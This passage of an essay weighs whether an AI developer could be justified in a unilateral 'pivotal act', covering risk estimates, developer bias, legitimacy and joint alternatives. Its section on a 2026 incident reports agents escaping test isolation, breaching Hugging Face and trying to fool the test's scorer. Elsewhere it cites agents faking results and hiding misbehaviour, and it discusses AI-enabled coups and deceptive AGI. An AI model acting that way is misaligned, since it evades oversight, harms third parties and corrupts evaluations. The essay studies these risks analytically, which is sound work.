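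Some people worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause that outcome. People have proposed plausible ways for an AGI to cause a catastrophe, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny".

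### Why the errors tend to favour deploying

The unilateralist's curse arises even if actors are as likely to underestimate an act's value as to overestimate it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that if actors are also optimistic, even a single actor may be likely to carry out a very harmful act. Suppose that optimism raises each developer's chance of wrongly approving the act from 10% to 30%. The chance that at least one of the five goes ahead then rises from 41% to 83%. Asking several developers doesn't remove a bias they all share, so the chance that a majority approves also rises, from 0.9% to 16%.

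Profit is the most obvious reason to expect such a bias. A company that decides its system is too dangerous loses revenue, and its staff may lose much of the value of their shares. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, relaying an article from Fortune, describes an industry in which safety checks compete with launch deadlines. People also find it hard to abandon years of work. For example, nearly all of the Manhattan Project's scientists stayed after learning that Germany had no bomb. A developer that fears losing its lead may also exaggerate how close its rivals are and how careless they would be.

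Staff selection is harder to notice because nobody has to change their mind. Suppose qualified people's estimates of a system's risk are spread evenly from 0 to 50%, and only those with estimates below 20% are willing to work on the system. The average estimate is 25% in the whole group but 10% inside the company. The staff could debate the question honestly for months without hearing from anyone who thinks the risk is 40%.

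Some people join an AI company because they are worried about AI, and they may be stricter about its systems than outsiders. But if they chose the company because they think a careful developer has to lead, they probably also believe that its rivals are dangerous and that their colleagues are unusually careful, and both beliefs would incline them to deploy.

At NASA, managers were more confident in the space shuttle than engineers were. NASA dismissed a warning from Roger Boisjoly and other engineers before the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at around one in 100, while managers put it at around one in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

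### What the Hugging Face incident showed about prediction

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. About 1,200 AI agents that it had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the internet, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Most of those were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

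OpenAI had not expected this. It wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had "tested and validated" the test environment, but the agents got out by combining flaws nobody had known about. It had also missed warnings. A team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after the main intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

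Outsiders did only somewhat better. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR judged that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without people's knowledge or permission, and expected these to become harder to stop in the coming months. But on 26 June, METR (2026) called it reassuring that OpenAI had caught its GPT-5.6 Sol model cheating and hiding misbehaviour, since this suggested that the company would also catch worse tendencies, though METR warned that nobody could confirm this without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, began work after OpenAI had disclosed the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she still had wrong, including the attack's scale and the agents' goals.

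This is good evidence that a developer can be badly wrong about what its systems will do. But one event can't show whether a developer is well calibrated, which means that events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. The attack would count heavily against a company that had put the chance at one in a million, but hardly at all against one that had said one in five. To judge OpenAI's calibration, people would need many forecasts for which it had stated probabilities beforehand.

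They would also need to know how many tests went as planned, because 80 failures in 800 tests would be far more alarming than 80 in 800,000. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. California has sued OpenAI, and SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during tests but published only 27.

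The test conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had left out safeguards that it uses in its products. It later found that adding the ordinary ChatGPT setup could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. This claim is weaker evidence, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitoring.

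California's attorney general argues that the attack was foreseeable, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. If he is right, OpenAI had enough information to expect the attack and ran the tests anyway; otherwise, it could not predict what its own models would do. Neither would help a developer persuade others to trust its estimate for a far more powerful system.

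### What an outside judge could ask for

Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, that researchers look for separate arguments leading to the same answer, and that one team attack a safety assessment while another defends it. They also suggest testing a method on smaller, more common accidents. Together with the lessons of the Hugging Face incident, this gives a judge several things to ask for:

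| Check | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates by people who work separately and haven't seen the developer's figures | Optimism and chance errors | Assumptions that everybody shares |
| Written reasons, with a probability for each step | Weak steps, and figures changed later to suit the decision | Dangers that nobody wrote down |
| A team rewarded for finding flaws in the safety argument | Problems the developer would rather not find | Failures unlike any seen before |
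| Forecasts of smaller events, such as escapes from tests | Overconfidence | Failures that occur only at full scale |
| Conditions for stopping, applied by someone outside the project | Sunk effort and fear of rivals | Warning signs that nobody listed |
| A complete record of tests and incidents | Selective reporting | Incidents that nobody noticed |

Forecasts of smaller events are useful because they can be checked before the deployment. Suppose a developer lists 100 separate failures, gives each a 1% chance of happening within three months, and then sees five of them happen. If its estimates were right and the failures were independent, the chance of five or more would be about one in 300, so the judge should stop relying on the developer's low probabilities.

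Conditions for stopping work best if they specify what to do when people are unsure. After the incident, OpenAI told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff had instead needed a reason to stop the test. A developer planning a pivotal act could make the same change by naming in advance the test results or news about rivals that would cancel the plan.

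Most of these checks are worth little if the developer controls the evidence. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. METR has also disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions in METR's June evaluation that depended on confidential information, and that any company in the *Frontier Risk Report* could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

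In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI may withhold information from one of the four, Apollo Research, and choose which staff Apollo speaks to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are good and the work is valuable, but the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

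That month, more than 100 researchers and others had signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out what would make evaluators' work credible. Its conditions include full editorial control for evaluators, no payment that depends on their findings, and freedom to say where they disagree with one another or with the company.

Suppose a judge thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and an assessor then approves it. If the assessor approves 95% of safe systems and 10% of dangerous ones, the judge should now be 90% confident that the system is safe. If the developer controls so much of the evidence that the assessor would approve 60% of dangerous systems, the judge should be only 61% confident. The approval may read the same in both cases, so the judge has to find out what the assessor could see and who could have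 stopped it from publishing a different answer.

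## Whether a developer has the right to impose the risk

The developer might have no right to deploy, even if outside judges have checked and corrected its estimates and still find that deploying would reduce the total danger. A surgeon who knows that an operation would save a patient's life has no right to perform it if the patient refuses. Legitimacy here means the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others, whether or not the decision is correct.

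### A case to test the principles

A company has built an AGI that could break into the data centres of its three rivals, destroy their chips and keep them from rebuilding. Two of the rivals are in other countries, and nobody outside the company knows about the plan. The judges agree on these numbers:

- If the company holds back, there is a 20% chance of human extinction.
- Deploying the system has a 5% chance of causing extinction.
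- If it doesn't, the chance of a later extinction is 8%.
- Even if all goes well, about 10,000 people die, because hospitals and other services lose computers they depend on.

The total risk of deploying is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.08, or 12.6%. With eight billion people alive, the company would save about 590 million lives in expectation.

### The lesser evil

In 1967, the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram that will kill five workers unless he steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people think he may steer, although the one worker has a right not to be killed. This is a lesser-evil justification, which permits someone to infringe a person's right if that is the only way to prevent a much greater harm. Yet hardly anyone thinks a surgeon may kill a healthy patient to give the organs to five others. A common explanation is that the surgeon needs the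 patient to die, whereas the driver would still save the five if the one worker jumped clear.

The company resembles the driver, since its plan doesn't require anyone to die. The 10,000 deaths are also few compared with 590 million. The 5% risk of extinction is harder to justify. Deploying adds five percentage points of risk from the company's own system and cuts later risk by 12.4 points, from 20% to 7.6%. It removes about 2.5 points for each point it adds, while the driver saves five people for each one he kills.

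People who accept lesser-evil justifications usually want the good to exceed the harm by a wide margin, but they disagree about how wide. Let m be the ratio they require. With a as the deployment risk, b as the background risk and k as the risk that remains after a harmless deployment, the company may deploy only if

b − (1 − a)k ≥ m × a,

which means that a can be at most (b − k)/(m − k). When m is 1, this is the ordinary break-even. Here are the limits for this case and for the earlier one in which extinction was almost certain otherwise:

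| Required ratio | Limit if b is 20% and k is 8% | Limit if b is 90% and k is 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 87% |
| 2 | 6% | 38% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 14% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 7% |

Someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely, but who also requires the tram driver's ratio of five lives saved for each one killed, can accept a deployment risk of only 14%, compared with Yudkowsky's limit of 50%.

The company can reasonably reply that the worker on the side track isn't one of the five, whereas the company endangers the same eight billion people it protects, and each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe falls from 20% to 12.6%. A wide margin makes sense when we sacrifice some people for others, but extinction would kill everyone. However, this reply doesn't apply to the 10,000 people the act would kill to protect everyone else.

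Courts have been stricter than most philosophers. In 1884, English judges convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a dying cabin boy, although they might have starved otherwise. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, does allow a "choice of evils" defence, but for crimes that require only recklessness, people lose it if they recklessly created the emergency or recklessly judged that they had to act. A company that spent years racing, and so raised the risk it now wants to remove, could be found reckless in both ways.

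### Defending others against the rivals

The law and most moral theories let people use force to protect a third person from an attacker if the force is necessary and proportionate. This justification is stronger than the lesser-evil justification because the attacker has lost the right not to be harmed. In *Killing in War* (2009), the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that people lose this right by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if they mean no harm. His example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may use force against the driver because the driver chose to do something he knew could endanger people.

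On this view, if a rival's system is likely to kill everyone, destroying its chips is a mild response, and it is permissible even when the rival sincerely believes the system is safe.

But the company's own system has a 5% chance of killing everyone, so the same principle might let somebody else use force against the company. The company can answer only that its risk is justified and its rivals' risk isn't. That answer depends on estimates of the risks, and each rival will make its own estimates.

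Defence of others also justifies harm only to the people responsible for the threat. A nurse in Kenya and a farmer in Peru did nothing to create it, and the company would expose both of them to a 5% risk of death. The hospital patients among the 10,000 are not responsible for the threat either. To justify endangering these bystanders, the company has to argue that the act is the lesser evil or that they would agree to it. Defence of others therefore justifies the damage to the rivals' property but very little of the danger to people.

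### Attacking before the threat is imminent

In December 1837, British forces crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that such an attack could be justified only by a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers and philosophers still distinguish pre-emptive war, which responds to an imminent attack, from preventive war, which responds to one that may come years later. Many accept pre-emptive war, but most reject preventive war.

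Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), thought Webster's test too narrow. He would allow a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intends harm, is actively preparing it, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. He thought Israel met these conditions in 1967. Most AI companies wouldn't meet the first condition for being a target, because they don't intend to kill anyone. One could instead require that the company plans to switch on a system that is likely to kill people.

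The company can object that it should be allowed to act at its last chance to prevent the harm, even if the harm is not yet close. If a kidnapper plans to kill a prisoner in a week, and the prisoner can escape only today, making the prisoner wait would be absurd. Likewise, a rival's AGI might be impossible to stop once it is running. The objection seems right to me, and it means imminence can't be an absolute requirement.

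But then the company must show that this is the last chance. If its 20% background risk is spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction in the first year is about 2.2%. The company would impose more risk in one day than the world would face in two years of trying law and diplomacy. But if the whole 20% falls in the next month, because a rival is about to switch on a system that nobody can control, the same act looks pre-emptive.

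The philosopher David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), asks what would happen if every state were permitted to wage preventive war. If two hostile states may each attack a possible future threat, each becomes such a threat to the other, and wars multiply. The same would be true of the company and its three rivals. McMahan adds that many people killed in a preventive war have not yet done anything to make themselves liable to attack.

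History also gives reasons to be cautious about the estimates. In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor to keep Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that it led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely because of weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist.

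### Emergency powers

Many constitutions give officials extra powers in an emergency. In the Roman Republic, a consul, usually on the Senate's advice, could appoint a dictator. The dictator did not declare the emergency himself, and he had to give up his powers within six months. When an officially proclaimed emergency threatens the life of the nation, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, lets governments suspend some rights, but not the protection against arbitrary deprivation of life.

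Private people also act in emergencies. A passer-by may break down a door to reach a child in a fire, but only because there is no time to call the fire brigade, and a court can later decide whether breaking in was reasonable. The company has had months or years to warn somebody while building its AGI. If its system can defeat every rival, including those that states protect, it isn't clear which court could hold the company to account afterwards.

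Walzer's idea of a "supreme emergency" is closer to the company's claim. He thought Britain might have been justified in bombing German cities while a Nazi victory was imminent, although this meant deliberately killing civilians. But he gave this permission to a political community facing destruction, and only while the danger lasted. Britain kept bombing cities long after the danger of defeat had passed, and most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died in those later years. A company that plans to keep its rivals from rebuilding needs to say who will decide that its emergency is over.

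### A right not to be put at risk

If someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour and the gun doesn't fire, the neighbour is unharmed and never finds out. Most people think the gunman has still wronged him. The company's 5% risk is like doing this to everybody with one bullet in a twenty-chamber revolver.

A right against every risk would forbid driving, since any driver might kill a pedestrian. Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as near-absolute, asked how small a probability of harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates a right, and found no natural cut-off. To get round this problem, Sven Ove Hansson proposed in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's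 advantage. Driving can pass this test because people who endanger each other by driving also benefit from being able to travel.

In the test case, the advantage is real if the numbers are right, but there is no system of mutual risk-taking, because other people can't expose the company to similar risks for good reasons of their own and have no say in the rules. If twenty companies claimed the same permission and each imposed an independent 5% risk of extinction, the total risk would be about 64%.

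John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, offers another account of why a gamble can wrong people even if it ends up harming no one. He argues that imposing a risk takes away safe options. For example, a hidden trap on a path deprives a walker of a safe route, even if the walker happens to miss the trap. The company would take away every option that doesn't include its 5% risk, such as a treaty that most countries might have preferred.

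A defender of deploying can correctly reply that holding back also leaves people with a 20% risk they didn't choose, but the company's rivals impose that risk. Under most moral traditions, killing is worse than failing to prevent a death, so the company's 5% would count more heavily than an equal risk from somebody else. People who judge acts only by their results reject this distinction, and for them the case for deploying is the 7.4-point reduction in risk.

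### Whether people would agree if they could be asked

Doctors operate on unconscious patients because they assume the patients would agree. The company could similarly argue that any informed person would prefer a 12.6% risk to a 20% one. The philosopher Johann Frick gives this argument a serious basis in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), where he argues that a policy can be justifiable to each person if it improves everybody's prospects beforehand, even though some people will turn out to be worse off. If nobody can tell in advance who the 10,000 victims will be, each person's risk of being among them is only one in 800,000.

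But doctors may presume consent only when they can't ask and have no reason to expect a refusal. The company could ask people, or at least their representatives, but stays silent because its rivals would react, whereas the patient is unconscious and can't be asked. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, said that a hypothetical contract, one people would have agreed to but never did, is "no contract at all". It may show that the terms are reasonable, but it doesn't bind anyone.

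Informed people also disagree about the size of the background risk. Anyone who puts it at 5% or less would see no gain in running a 5% risk to remove it. The median researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave 5%, so if the researchers treat their answers as the background risk, at least half of them would refuse. The result of the test case depended heavily on the assumption that the judges agree on 20%.

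### What people say they would accept

The most direct evidence comes from the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, which questioned 933 Australians. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Under Bostrom's simplest model, a 33% risk would be acceptable for the same 20 extra years of life. So the half who refused either misjudge their own interests or object to something that life expectancy leaves out.

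In the same survey, 80% of respondents supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

These answers count against a company that offers prosperity in return for risk, but they don't settle whether a pivotal act is justified, because none of the questions was about a dangerous act that reduces a larger danger. Someone who refuses a 1% risk for the sake of a longer life might still accept a 5% risk to avoid a 20% one. The support for delay shows that people will give up a lot to lower the risk, but also that most would accept a slower and safer way to lower it.

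Americans seem less cautious about AI in general. In a survey that the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) published in July, 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its potential benefits, and 35.6% agreed that, given those benefits, not creating it would be irresponsible. But neither statement included a probability of disaster, so someone could think creating AI is right and still reject a 1% risk of disaster.

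Other polls measure how much danger people expect rather than how much they would accept. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters may tolerate the risk, as a developer might conclude, but they may just as well feel that they can't do anything about it, or not have thought through what their answer means.

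The public would not necessarily consent to the risk if it knew what the experts know. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) cites a survey in which 912 college graduates put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 2%. The AI experts in the same research put it at 3%, so telling these graduates the experts' figure would hardly have changed their view of the danger.

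People's answers to such questions are easily changed, though. *The psychology of existential risk* (2019), an article on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, concluded from a series of experiments that ordinary people's views on how bad extinction would be may shift with small changes in wording, partly because most had not thought much about it. A poll can therefore show that consent is doubtful, but a favourable result wouldn't amount to consent.

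Developers have mostly not asked the public how much risk it would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one leading company had done so, and gave its framework 0% for consulting the public or regulators on its risk tolerance. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs an AI developer, has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20%.

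### What "illegitimate" can mean

Critics often call a pivotal act illegitimate, which can mean several different things. Andrew Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* originally recommended giving outsiders evidence that would support "legitimate global regulatory efforts". A commenter objected that the word "legitimate" blends separate claims, as if each implied the others. If somebody had developed a COVID test in 2020, for example, critics who called it "not legitimate" might have meant that it didn't work, that it had bad side effects, that the regulator had not approved it, or that the inventor's boss wouldn't allow it.

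Critch agreed with this and called it his favourite piece of feedback on the post. He replaced the phrase with "global regulatory efforts from a broader base of consensual actors", which at least makes clear that he was worried about consent.

The company in the test case faces four such complaints, and an answer to one may do nothing for the others:

| Complaint | Why it applies to the company | What would answer it |
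|---|---|---|
| The act is illegal | It breaks into computers and destroys property in several countries | A change in the law of each country |
| The company is unaccountable | Nobody can stop it beforehand or punish it afterwards | An outside body with a veto, and courts it can't overpower |
| The act is unfair | Everyone bears the risk, but the company gains the power | Shared control, and compensation for victims |
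| The act is likely to fail | Rivals or governments may resist | Better evidence that it would work |

The last complaint is about the estimates, so it belongs in the calculation of risk. If the judges' 12.6% already includes the chance of resistance, critics can't count it again as an objection about legitimacy. The other three complaints would apply even if the act were certain to succeed.

Illegality is probably the weakest objection, because laws can be bad. People who hid refugees from the Nazis were breaking the law. Unaccountability is a more serious objection, because a group that has made an honest mistake can still correct it if somebody has the power to make the group stop.

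### Who would rule afterwards

An AI that can stop every rival project could also stop one run by an army or a political opponent. The company that controls the AI must keep this ability to prevent rivals from rebuilding, and it will decide which projects count as dangerous, so it could in effect become a government.

*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains why AI would make it easier for a few people to seize power. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials who obey, and those people can refuse. Once AI systems can do their work, a leader may no longer need them. The paper's three main concerns are AI workforces loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties built into a system, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

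A pivotal act depends on exclusive access, because the developer must be able to do something nobody else can resist. The researchers recommend sharing such capabilities among several independent groups, auditing for hidden loyalties, and setting rules against helping coups. A developer that shares its system with groups that might object can't easily keep its plan secret.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* added that a person who uses AI to seize power probably makes it easier for a misaligned AI to do the same, because the person has to trust the AI with the takeover and can't easily use other people to control it at the same time. If so, a developer that prepares its system to resist governments may raise its own deployment risk, perhaps above the 5% in the test case.

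The calculation can include the risk of tyranny. In the test case, humanity avoids extinction 87.4% of the time if the company deploys. Suppose that in those cases there is a 10% chance of permanent tyranny, and that tyranny is half as bad as extinction. This adds the equivalent of about 4.4 percentage points of extinction risk, raising the total from 12.6% to 17.0%. If the chance of tyranny is above about 17%, deploying is worse than holding back.

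Nate Soares of MIRI takes the worry seriously but still thinks a small group may have to act. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (So8res, 2022), he calls it morally imperative that no small part of humanity directly decide how the future goes. He compares a modern society that fixes its values forever to the Romans doing so 2,000 years ago. He proposes that the group end the danger from AGI and then hand the question of what to do next to a process that leaves room for moral progress.

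He gives several reasons to expect the group would hand over its power. Without the threat of extinction, humanity would have time to think. Alignment researchers already work on how to hand over the decision, and as far as he knows, all the serious ones are trying to avoid imposing their own values on the future. He also thinks anyone capable enough to solve alignment is more likely to be wise enough not to rule.

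I find the last reason weak. Julius Caesar was extremely capable, and he turned Rome's emergency office of dictator into a position for life. Also, the researchers' good intentions matter only if the researchers are in charge. In a real company, they answer to executives and owners, and a government may take over the project once it understands what the system can do. Soares describes what a decent group should do with the power, but the rest of the world needs a way to make the group do it.

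One of his readers argued that no neutral process exists, because choosing how values should develop already favours some values over others. A defender answered that the aim was only for the people who operate the AI not to favour their own present values over everyone else's. That aim is sensible, but the operators would still choose the process, and people who disagreed with their choice could not reverse it.

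Another commenter doubted that a worldwide collaboration would be ideal, and listed the end of slavery, the end of smallpox and the Moon landing as wise moves that didn't look like worldwide collaborations. Smallpox is an odd example, because the World Health Organization led the eradication campaign with support from both the United States and the Soviet Union.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI policy, called planning on a pivotal act risky and said that nobody yet knows how feasible international cooperation is. Rob Bensinger, who had helped Soares edit the post, replied that AI would go from matching top scientists to far surpassing them in perhaps only one to five years, too little time to build new institutions slowly. If Bensinger is right, there may not be time to get everyone to agree. But a few governments could answer within weeks, so a shortage of time doesn't explain why the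 developer should decide.

### Whether a government could authorise it

If the company told its own government and the government approved the plan by law, that would answer some of the complaints. The act would be legal at home, someone other than the company would have judged the evidence, and voters could remove the officials who approved it. A democratic government also has a better claim than a company to decide what risks its citizens run.

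Even at home, a government can authorise only so much. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects in a rescue, and it rejected the argument that they would soon die anyway. It did not rule out shooting down a plane that carried only the attackers. By this reasoning, a government could approve the destruction of a rival's chips but not an act that it knows will kill 10,000 patients. The reasoning applies less clearly to the 5% risk, because the court was considering near-certain deaths, and the people at risk here are also the people the act protects.

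Other countries present a bigger problem. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a law passed by Congress leaves about 96% of those at risk without a vote. The American government approved the Castle Bravo test of 1954, and the fallout reached inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands. The islanders petitioned the United Nations that year to stop the tests, but the United States went on testing there until 1958. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests in the Pacific. France's own approval of the tests had not settled the matter for its neighbours. (The court never ruled on whether the tests were lawful, because France announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere.)

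States routinely endanger foreigners, for example with nuclear weapons and carbon emissions, and nobody could get eight billion people to agree to anything. If legitimacy required everyone's consent, no decision about AGI would be legitimate, including a decision to hold back. It is more reasonable to require that the people at risk have representatives who can see the evidence and refuse the risk. The UN Security Council would come closer to this than one government, although only five of its fifteen members have a veto. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues have drafted would come closer still for the states that join it, because they would agree on the rules before anybody knew whose system was at stake.

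A single government's approval might also worsen the problem of who rules afterwards, because the head of government would control both the AI and the army, while the company's executives would have had only the AI. Davidson and his colleagues worry about national leaders as well as company executives, since a system that can stop foreign rivals can also be used against a parliament or a court. To answer the complaint about accountability, the authorisation would have to divide control so that neither the company nor the head of government could use the system alone.

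## How rivals would react, and what could be done jointly instead

Even a government-authorised plan for a pivotal act can do harm before anyone carries it out, because rivals who expect the act may race harder or attack first. If developers and states could end the danger together, nobody would need to attempt such an act.

### What the plan does before the act

Andrew Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* asks readers to imagine an institution that spends years preparing to shut down every other AGI project by force. He uses "force" to mean anything that violates or threatens other people's property, even if nobody gets hurt. He expects the institution to run into trouble long before it has an AGI.

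A team planning a pivotal act has to hire people who will take, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Its members find it hard to deal with other institutions in good faith, and those institutions stop wanting to work with them. They also come to distrust each other as the team grows, because a recruit who questions the plan starts to look like someone who might betray it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive would have to wonder whether staff who are willing to attack other companies for the greater good might take the AGI and use it against their own company. If the team gets a powerful system, it will feel pressure to act before competitors can stop it, which makes rash decisions more likely.

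Rivals will probably find out about the plan, because staff change jobs. Suppose 100 people know about it at any time, 15 of them leave each year, and each leaver has a 2% chance of telling a rival. The chance that at least one tells a rival within five years is 1 − 0.98⁷⁵, or 78%. The Manhattan Project had far stricter security than an AI company, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its bomb design to the Soviet Union.

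Rivals who learn of the plan will fear for their work and their lives, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong. Critch expects them to take more risks to build the AI first. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this, because teams in it cut more corners the more they fear a rival's success. Rivals would have good reason to fear a developer that intends to destroy their chips.

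Rivals' fear of the plan raises the risk even if the developer never gets to act. In the earlier test case, where a company could destroy its three rivals' chips, deploying the system cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 12.6%. If the company has only a one-in-four chance of ever building such a system, planning the act lowers the risk by about 1.9 percentage points on average. The plan would then do more harm than good if rivals' fear added just two points to the background risk.

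Somebody as pessimistic as Yudkowsky will give less weight to the risk that frightened rivals add, because if the background risk is already 95%, they can add at most five percentage points. But rivals can also defend themselves, which makes a pivotal act less likely to work however high the background risk is.

These are predictions, because Critch knew of no successful AI company with such a plan. His prediction about rivals' fear is probably more reliable than the one about the team's morale, since wartime projects have held large teams together against an enemy. But those projects had their governments' support, which a company with a secret plan would lack.

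### Whether the developer has to do everything itself

Critch accepts that AGI and less careful rivals are dangerous, but he denies that the first careful developer should therefore attack its rivals. He thinks that conclusion rests on a fallacy, that the developer has to do everything itself. Before the developer has AGI, it will probably have other systems whose abilities surprise people. It can demonstrate these to neutral, influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation.

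He still thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware by force, quickly and without explosives, in case an AGI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. But he doesn't want AI developers to prepare them. A developer would have its AGI carry out the attack, or at least recommend it, and the AGI might be deceiving its developer. A public emergency service could work without an AGI, and could also shut down the careful developer's system if it went wrong.

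One reader replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who favour a pivotal act usually imagine a world in which they worry about extinction and most institutions don't. Telling them that preventing it is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations to care. On this reading, they are much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading governments, rather than committing a fallacy. Another reader thought that most of them would agree that a pivotal act will probably fail, but consider regulation even less likely to succeed.

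That correction seems fair. The argument, as people usually state it, leaves out its premise that nobody else can be persuaded in time, though "fallacy" is too strong a word for a disagreement about probabilities. A developer that relies on the argument should say whom it tried to persuade and what evidence it gave them.

A third reader described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a plan with less of one needs more of the other. Someone who could align an unlimited AI in a basement would need no political help, and someone who already ruled the world would need no AI, but any realistic plan needs some of both. The same reader thought that a shock such as COVID-19 can change officials' priorities without making them more competent, so people who have prepared can suddenly get a lot done. If so, a frightening demonstration is useful mainly to those who already have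 a workable regulation to offer.

Events in 2026 gave both sides some support. Fortune (2026) reported that American export controls had made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. So a government can act quickly against a particular model, but persuading one to slow the whole field has proved much harder.

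### Pivotal processes and the "AI immune system"

Critch agrees that humanity needs to change course sharply, and objects only to a single actor making the whole change. He calls the change a pivotal outcome. When many institutions each bring about part of it, he calls this a pivotal process.

His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of devices can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed and built the devices and installed them in their own territories.

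Critch thinks the joint process is safer because the world changes piece by piece, and in some ways easier because nobody has to alarm other groups or recruit people who think like villains. He cites Yudkowsky's claim that no weak act could stop every rival, and reasons that if any single act has to be that powerful, people should avoid leaving it to a single actor. He admits that the coordination would be very difficult and doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

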